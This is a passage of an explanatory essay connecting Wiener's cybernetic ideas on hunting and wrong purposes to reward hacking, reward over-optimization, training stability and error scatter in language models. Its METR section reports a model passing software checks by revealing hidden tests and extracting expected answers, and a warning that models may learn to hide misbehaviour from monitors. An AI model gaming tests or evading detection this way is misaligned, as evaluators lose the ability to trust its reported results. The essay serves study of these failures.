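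The surplus equals the daily excess multiplied by the number of days before anyone acts. The wrong purpose causes the excess, and the delay determines how large the surplus grows. Faster production adds more surplus for each day of delay. If the factory doubles its output while sales stay the same, the daily excess rises from 40,000 to 140,000, and the owner has to check every two days instead of every seven to keep the surplus down to 280,000.

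In hunting, delay makes a correction continue after the error has changed sign, but the factory's error never changes sign. It keeps growing until someone notices, and by then the damage may be permanent. A stronger correction may not help. Wiener mentioned a driver who hits a wall before he can react. At 30 metres a second, a car travels 45 metres during a reaction time of a second and a half, so the driver would hit a wall 40 metres away before braking.

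The bottle factory could also hunt if an alarmed owner shut it until the shelves were empty and then ran it at full speed again. Wiener didn't discuss that possibility, and his examples of supervision all end in a single disaster instead of an oscillation.

Wiener also claimed more broadly that such problems arise whenever two controllers work together on very different time scales, whichever is faster. His own example of a ship contradicts this. Its steering engine must be much faster than the compass loop that commands it, or the ship hunts. The difference in speed is useful there because the engine does only what the last command requires, and the next command can reverse it. A fast machine under a slow supervisor is dangerous when it can do something irreversible between checks.

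In the 1961 chapter, Wiener answered people who said that they could always turn a learning machine off. They could do so in time only if they knew that the danger point had come, and having built the machine does not guarantee that they will know. Failsafe devices make a breakdown harmless, as when a pump fails by emptying itself instead of exploding. Wiener thought they were useful against dangers that designers already understand but of very little value against others. A machine that efficiently pursues the wrong purpose has not broken down, so a device that responds only to breakdowns would not stop it.

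### Samuel's reply

Samuel answered Wiener in *Science* in September 1960. His central argument, quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel*, is that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that apart from an occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". In his view, any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or subsidiary intentions that follow from them by rules the programmer wrote.

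This is a good answer to anyone who fears a rebellious machine. Wiener had encouraged that fear by citing the novelist Samuel Butler, who had predicted that machines might take control of mankind, and by comparing an intelligent machine to a slave who outwits his master. But the war game and the bottle factory go wrong because the machine follows its instructions, which doesn't require a will. If a machine's intentions are exactly those its programmer specified, then a machine given the wrong goal will pursue it, so Samuel's premise supports this part of Wiener's argument. In the war game, giving up the cities would be what Samuel called a subsidiary intention, since it follows from the scoring rules although nobody asked for it.

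The two men disagreed over what it means to put something into a machine. A few lines of code for finding prime numbers determine that the millionth prime is 15,485,863, but the programmer may not know this until the machine prints it. Similarly, Samuel's instructions determined how his program would change its weights, but he could not foresee all the moves that would result. He was right that everything the program did followed from those instructions and its games, but that doesn't help a supervisor who has to work out the consequences before the machine acts.

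Samuel held to his view for at least two decades. In draft comments on one of Wiener's earlier papers, written for Pesi Masani, Samuel (1981) accused the later Wiener of an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation and judged his fears largely unjustified. The lack of a disaster by then is weak evidence for that judgment, because Wiener's warning applied to learning machines that act too fast for people to interrupt, and few, if any, such machines controlled factories or weapons by 1981.

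The drafts also show how much the two men agreed on. Samuel quoted Wiener's 1952 remark that the dangers of the machine are those of "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings", and wrote that this conclusion was still valid. He complained that Wiener's followers blamed the computer for human failings. Wiener's examples do not require blaming the computer, since a person chose the goal in each.

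## How does hunting compare with reward hacking and other failures of optimization?

In Wiener's examples of the war game and the bottle factory, the machine works perfectly but pursues the wrong goal, whereas a hunting machine fails to reach a goal that nobody disputes. AI researchers now study both kinds of failure, as well as others that look like hunting on a graph but aren't.

### One room, three faults

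A controller is meant to keep a room at 20 degrees. Every ten minutes it can warm or cool the room by up to 3 degrees. Nothing else changes the temperature except an occasional draught. The room has been at 17 degrees for some time.

Suppose each reading reaches the controller ten minutes late and the correction is strong, with a gain of 1.2. The temperature, taken every ten minutes, runs 17, 20, 23, 23, 20, 17 and then repeats. Its average is exactly the target of 20, but the room never settles there. If an engineer cuts the gain to 0.25, the room reaches 19.8 in an hour and settles at 20 without overshooting.

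Suppose instead that the thermometer responds without delay but reads 3 degrees high. When the room is at 17 degrees, it shows the target of 20, so the controller measures no error and does nothing. If a draught cools the room to 15, the controller brings it back to 17. A lower gain slows this recovery, but the room still ends up at 17, because the gain multiplies the measured error, which is zero at that temperature.

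In the final case, the controller has an accurate thermometer and a second vent that blows warm air straight at the thermometer. A given amount of fuel can raise the whole room by 1 degree or the thermometer alone by 10. The controller tries both vents and keeps using whichever reduces the measured error more per unit of fuel. It soon settles on warming the thermometer, which shows 20 while the room stays at 17, and a lower gain only delays this. If a draught then cools the room to 12, the controller warms the thermometer a little more.

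| Fault | Reading | Room | Effect of a lower gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late, strong correction | Swings between 17 and 23 | Swings between 17 and 23 | Room settles at 20 |
| Thermometer 3 degrees high | 20 | Held at 17 | Room returns to 17 more slowly |
| Vent aimed at the thermometer | 20 | Stays wherever it happens to be | Thermometer reaches 20 more slowly |

The bad thermometer is easy to correct for because it always reads 3 degrees too high, so the owner can just set the dial to 23. A fixed adjustment doesn't work for the vent, because the gap between the reading and the room's actual temperature depends on what the controller does, and may be 3 degrees one day and 8 another. The owner has to keep the warm air off the thermometer or find another way to measure the room's temperature.

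### Goodhart's law

A thermometer reading is a proxy for the warmth of a room. Nearly every controller regulates a proxy, since it can respond only to what it measures, and this does no harm as long as the proxy and the goal change together. The second vent lets the controller change the reading without warming the room.

The British economist Charles Goodhart described a similar problem in monetary policy in 1975. Goodhart's law holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone relies on it for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. AI researchers call it reward hacking when a system scores well on its proxy in a way that defeats the proxy's purpose. The room with the vent is an example, but the room with the bad thermometer is not, because the thermometer's error was present before the controller did anything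 and does not grow when the controller works harder.

People hack rewards too. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes a delivery company that pays drivers a bonus for parcels delivered and counts a parcel as delivered when the driver scans its barcode at the address. A driver can scan a parcel there and keep it, and it still counts as delivered. The paper compares this with the American bank Wells Fargo, which was accused of rewarding staff so heavily for opening extra accounts that they opened fake ones.

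A proxy that no system can hack, however hard the system pursues it, must rank all possible ways of behaving in the same order as the true goal does, unless the proxy is trivial. Skalse and colleagues published this result in 2022, and Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) summarise it in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. Writing such a proxy would require knowing how the true goal ranks every behaviour, and anyone who knew that would hardly need a proxy. The practical question is therefore how far a system can push an imperfect proxy before the proxy diverges from the goal.

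### A score that rises and then falls

Developers of language models show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and train a reward model to predict the choice. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The score is a proxy for what people would prefer.

In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied what happens as this second stage continues. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges, because asking people to judge every answer would have been too expensive. They trained smaller reward models on the gold model's choices and optimized against those. As Aouad and colleagues recount, the gold score at first rose like the square root of the distance from the original model, then stalled or fell beyond some point.

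The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, K, which measures how much the new mix of answers differs from the old one. The simplest way to increase it is to generate n answers and keep the one with the highest proxy score. For this method, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives the result in essentially this form:

change in true score = b√K − cK

Here b is how much the proxy helps at first, and c is how quickly its faults offset that help. The table uses invented values, b = 2 and c = 0.5.

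| Divergence K | Answers to choose from | Change in true score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | about 6 | 1.5 |
| 4 | about 150 | 2.0 |
| 9 | about 22,000 | 1.5 |
| 16 | about 24 million | 0 |

The highest-scoring of 150 answers is usually a good one. As the number of answers grows to 24 million, the top proxy score keeps rising, but the top answer is more likely to be one that the reward model has scored too highly, and all the benefit of choosing by score is lost.

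Over-optimization differs from overshoot, although its name and its graph both suggest the comparison. The graph's horizontal axis is the amount of optimization, not time, and the curve never returns to its peak. A steering engine that passes its target turns back because the error changes sign, but an optimizer that passes the peak gets no such signal, because its own score is still improving.

The remedies also differ. Halving the training speed does not prevent reward hacking, because the true score follows the same curve and only takes twice as long to fall. Limiting how far the model may move does help, and developers commonly do this by subtracting from the score a penalty for divergence. But the limit works well only if it is near the peak of the true score, and developers cannot locate that peak from the proxy score. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore recommends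 testing the finished system with human judgments held back from training. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes another approach, which is to train several reward models and treat their disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. This fails if one behavior can wrongly raise the scores from all of them.

Later work has found the same pattern without a separate reward model. In direct preference optimization, developers train the language model directly on human comparisons. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a finding by Rafailov and colleagues that this method also over-optimizes, even before the model has gone through the training data once. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that the pattern persists when developers leave the model unchanged and only select among its answers. The problem remains because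 the comparisons are themselves a limited sample of what people want.

How much would more comparisons help? Aouad and colleagues proved an upper limit for a simplified case in which the true quality of answers follows a bell curve. With M comparisons and a divergence of K, the best possible improvement grows roughly as

√(the smaller of log M and K)

Because of the logarithm, adding data helps only slowly. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the ceiling by only about 41 per cent, and doubling the data justifies raising K by only about 0.7. Allowing more divergence than that gains nothing and risks over-optimization. In the simplified case, this limit applies to any method of learning from the comparisons, so a better reward model cannot overcome it.

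They then tested the formula on real language models. A reward model with 70 billion parameters stood in for the human judges, and the proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion. For each of 1,000 prompts, they generated 600 answers and paired them off, which gave 300,000 comparisons. The formula accounted for 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in the results and fitted better than the alternatives they tried. This is good evidence about the size of the ceiling, although the judge was still a model, and people are less consistent. Another limitation is that the formula gives the height of the peak but not how steep the fall is beyond it.

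### Eleven hours or two hundred and seventy

A recent evaluation shows how far a measured target can differ from the intended one. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. In June 2026, METR reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

The intended target is solving a set of software tasks, and the measured target is passing METR's checks on each solution. On some tasks the model tried to pass the checks without solving the task. In one case it put code that revealed the hidden tests into its intermediate submissions, and in another it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. METR detected such cheating more often in this model than in any public model it had tested with the same software. The model's time horizon depends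 on how these attempts are counted.

| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

The highest figure, 270 hours, is about 24 times the lowest, 11.3 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the lowest would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while the highest is nearly seven working weeks.

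METR considers none of the three figures robust. The lowest may be too low, because a model that cheated on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. It may also be too high, if some cheating went undetected. Excluding the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most, which is why the interval is so wide. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating rate may also depend on the wording of the task and the surrounding prompts. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, though METR states that it changed no conclusions as a result.

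This case resembles the room with the second vent, because extracting the answer affects the measuring instrument without doing the task. Reducing the controller's gain would not help, and it is hard to say what that would mean here. METR's remedy is to add a second measurement by having reviewers check how the model passed as well as whether it did.

That instrument can become a target too. METR found it reassuring that the cheating was so open, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. It warned that if future models appear to misbehave much less, they may only have learned to avoid detection. It approved of OpenAI's decision not to train the model against its written reasoning, because such training would have pushed the model to hide its intentions there. The written reasoning is like a second thermometer in the room that the owner deliberately keeps disconnected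 from the controller.

### Where the mathematics is the same

Training a model can also fail by hunting, and here the comparison is exact. Most training uses gradient descent, which repeatedly moves each adjustable number in the direction that reduces the loss, a measure of the model's error. Take a single number x whose best value is 0, with

loss = ½ax²

where a is the curvature, or how sharply the loss bends upward on either side of the minimum. The slope at x is ax. If s is the step size, each step subtracts s times the slope, so

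new x = (1 − sa) × old x

This is the same recurrence as for the air conditioner with a prompt reading, with sa as the gain. The gain limit is 2, so x diverges if the step size s exceeds 2/a, where a is the curvature. With a curvature of 10, the limit on the step size is 0.2.

A designer can easily exceed this limit in training, because nobody knows the curvature in advance and it differs between directions. Suppose the loss has a curvature of 50 in a steep direction and 1 in a shallow one. The steep direction requires a step size below 0.04. At that size, each step removes less than 4 per cent of the error in the shallow direction, so halving it takes at least 17 steps. The designer has to choose between slow progress in the shallow direction and hunting in the steep one.

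Delay also makes training less stable. When many computers share the training and do not wait for one another, some apply slopes that are already out of date. If every slope is one step old, the recurrence is the same as in the late thermometer example, and the largest safe step size falls from 2/a to 1/a.

In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021), Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found that networks often end up right at the stability limit. They trained networks with a fixed step size s, using all the data at every step. The largest curvature of the loss rose until it reached about 2/s, then hovered just above that value. The simple theory predicts that training should diverge there, but the loss went up and down from step to step and kept falling over longer stretches.

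A small change to the example shows how this is possible. Suppose the curvature is also an adjustable number, y, so that the loss is ½yx². With a step size of 0.1, the limit on y is 20. If x starts at 1 and y at 21, each step at first reverses x and makes it about 10 per cent larger, but also lowers y by 0.05x². After ten steps x has grown to 1.8 and y has just dropped below 20, so the swings begin to shrink. Large swings therefore reduce the curvature until the same step size is safe. In a real network the rest of the training tends to raise the curvature again, which is why the curvature stays near the limit. Wiener's amplifier, whose gain drops as its input grows, limits its own oscillation in much the same way.

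In *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2025), Cohen and another group of colleagues averaged out the oscillation to get an equation for the smoother path underneath. The equation closely predicted the long-run course of training in their experiments. So a network can hunt in a few steep directions and still make steady progress in the others, which a ship's rudder cannot do because it moves along only one axis.

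Damping a training run doesn't correct a loss that rewards the wrong thing. If the loss rewards warming the thermometer instead of the room, a well-damped run will produce a system that warms the thermometer.

### Steady errors and scatter

A finished model can also fail without any fixed wrong goal, by giving a different wrong answer each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked which kind of failure is more common as models become more capable. They put the same question to a model at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

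error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers scatter around their average. "Error-incoherence" is the share of the error that comes from variance. It runs from 0, when the model makes the same mistake every time, to 1, when its mistakes average out.

They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025, on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The clearest result was that the longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from scatter. Hard questions take longer, so they also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were more scattered, although about equally accurate.

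The results on model size are weaker. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors overall. Their errors became more consistent on easy questions and more scattered on the hardest ones, though Hägele and colleagues describe the trend on the hardest questions as noisy. Averaging several answers reduced the scatter in proportion to their number, as expected statistically. Hägele and colleagues concluded that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are likely to resemble industrial accidents more than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

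RobertM, in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objected to the measure. Because it is a ratio, a model that rarely errs can still count as highly incoherent if its few errors are scattered, and a rock counts as perfectly coherent. He argued that a high incoherence score therefore doesn't show that a capable system would fail to pursue a harmful goal. He also noted that in another model family, Gemma 3, larger models were less scattered in four of the five groups of questions. Someone replying on the paper's behalf agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated the implications for alignment.

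*Another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* questions the result on length, on the grounds that many questions may allow more wrong answers after a long chain of plausible reasoning than after a short one. Long attempts would then scatter more whichever model made them. Comparing long and short attempts at the same question can't rule this out, because the comparison doesn't control for how many answers each length of reasoning makes plausible.

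Hägele and colleagues themselves state a more serious limit for the comparison with reward hacking. They chose tasks with clear right answers, for which they believed the training goals were not meaningfully wrong. Where the training goal is wrong, they expect that error to dominate as models improve, because the other errors shrink and this one does not. Their study therefore provides little evidence about how often capable models will hack a reward, and METR's result suggests that such hacking is not rare.

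Error-incoherence also doesn't show whether a system is hunting, because it depends on whether runs agree with one another, and hunting is a pattern within a single run. Suppose an experimenter restarts the room with the late heater 30 times from 17 degrees and reads the temperature after 20 minutes. It is 23 every time, so all the error is bias and error-incoherence is 0, although the room is hunting. If the experimenter reads the temperature at random moments instead, the average is 20, all the error is variance and error-incoherence is 1. A room with random draughts and no hunting would give the same score.

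Scatter and hunting also call for opposite treatment, because adding feedback can reduce scatter, whereas hunting comes from feedback that is already there. Hägele and colleagues observe that variance usually builds up over a sequence of actions unless something corrects it. For example, if random draughts change a room's temperature by about 1 degree at each step, the room will typically be about 10 degrees off after 100 uncorrected steps. Promptly correcting half the error at each step (a gain of 0.5) would keep the typical error near 1.2 degrees.

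One of their experiments may contain both. They trained small models to imitate an optimizer descending a loss whose curvatures differed by a factor of 50, and found that larger models reduced bias faster than variance. The optimizer took steps of a fixed length, so in one dimension it normally cannot stop at the minimum. From 0.3 on one side, a step of 1 takes it to 0.7 on the other, and the next step brings it back to 0.3. A model that imitated it perfectly would therefore hunt near the minimum, and bias and variance alone do not distinguish hunting from random drift.

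A researcher looking for hunting in an AI agent would have to follow one long task and check whether the errors alternate. For example, the agent might fix one part of a program but break another, then fix the second and break the first again. The study did not examine the correlation of errors within a single transcript, according to the reply to RobertM.

*the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* proposes another useful test, which its author has not run. The author suspects that on long tasks a model often loses track of an instruction it read early on. If so, repeating the instruction just before the decision should correct the behaviour, which would show that the fault lay in the information reaching the decision and not in the goal.

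### Which part of the loop failed?

That test is a way to find the faulty part of a system, and Chin and colleagues have tried to do the same for loss of control in general. They define control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them. In their scheme, control can fail because someone cannot set or change a goal, because the loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention fails, because the system lacks the capacity to deal with disturbances, or because its parts pursue conflicting goals.

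Two of the three rooms are easy to classify. The thermometer that reads high is a failure of sensing, and the vent is what Chin and colleagues call a misaligned proxy. The late heater fits several of their categories. They list out-of-date information as a failure of sensing. They list the howl of a microphone placed in front of its own loudspeaker, which gets louder with each pass around the loop, as a failure of decision-making. A correct action at the wrong time, such as an operation that comes too late, is a failure of intervention, and a thermostat that takes hours to register a change lacks capacity.

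No part of the late heater is faulty, so testing the parts one by one would not reveal the problem. Its gain of 1.2 would be safe with a prompt reading, and its ten-minute delay would be harmless with a gain of 0.25. Chin and colleagues recognise that failures can arise from interactions, but the main interaction they discuss is between a system's capacity and the alignment of its goals. They show that the space shuttle *Challenger* accident involved both, because a seal could not withstand the cold and the goal of launching quickly conflicted with the goal of launching safely. Their scheme is a good checklist for an investigator, but it does not measure the combination of gain and delay that determines whether a loop is stable.

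The checklist can miss positive feedback, as a case of two booksellers on Amazon shows. Their pricing programs reacted to each other until one book cost more than $23 million. Chin and colleagues class this as a conflict between the two sellers' goals, but it is also positive feedback. If one program always charged 30 per cent more than the other, and the other always matched it, a $30 book would pass $23 million after 52 rounds. If the first program undercut the second instead, the sellers' goals could conflict just as much without any runaway.

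Chin and colleagues draw directly on cybernetics, citing Wiener's 1948 book for the idea of control through feedback and taking their requirement of sufficient capacity from Ashby's 1956 law of requisite variety. The other links are looser. Aouad and colleagues cite Wiener for his 1960 warning about wrong purposes, not for hunting. The main text of *The Hot Mess of AI* treats language models as dynamical systems but mentions neither Wiener nor cybernetics. The step-size limit follows from the same line of algebra, so it needs no historical link.

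Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues (2026), in *When control meets large language models*, claim the most continuity with early cybernetics. They trace a line from Wiener and from Ashby's homeostat to the training of language models on human preferences. They describe this training as a control loop in which the model is the system being controlled, human feedback is the signal and the learning algorithm is the controller.

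This is true of the whole process but misleading about the stage where over-optimization happens. Usually, people compare answers first, and developers then optimize against a fixed reward model. During this second stage, the feedback loop runs through the reward model rather than "through us", as Wiener put it. If the answers get worse, the controller receives no signal that people dislike them.

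Developers can put people back in the feedback loop by collecting new comparisons and training again. This adds a delay between an error and its correction, so in principle the process could hunt. If raters found one model's answers too long, retraining might make the next model's answers too short, and the model after that might give answers that are too long again. This is a conjecture, but developers could check it by plotting answer length across model versions.
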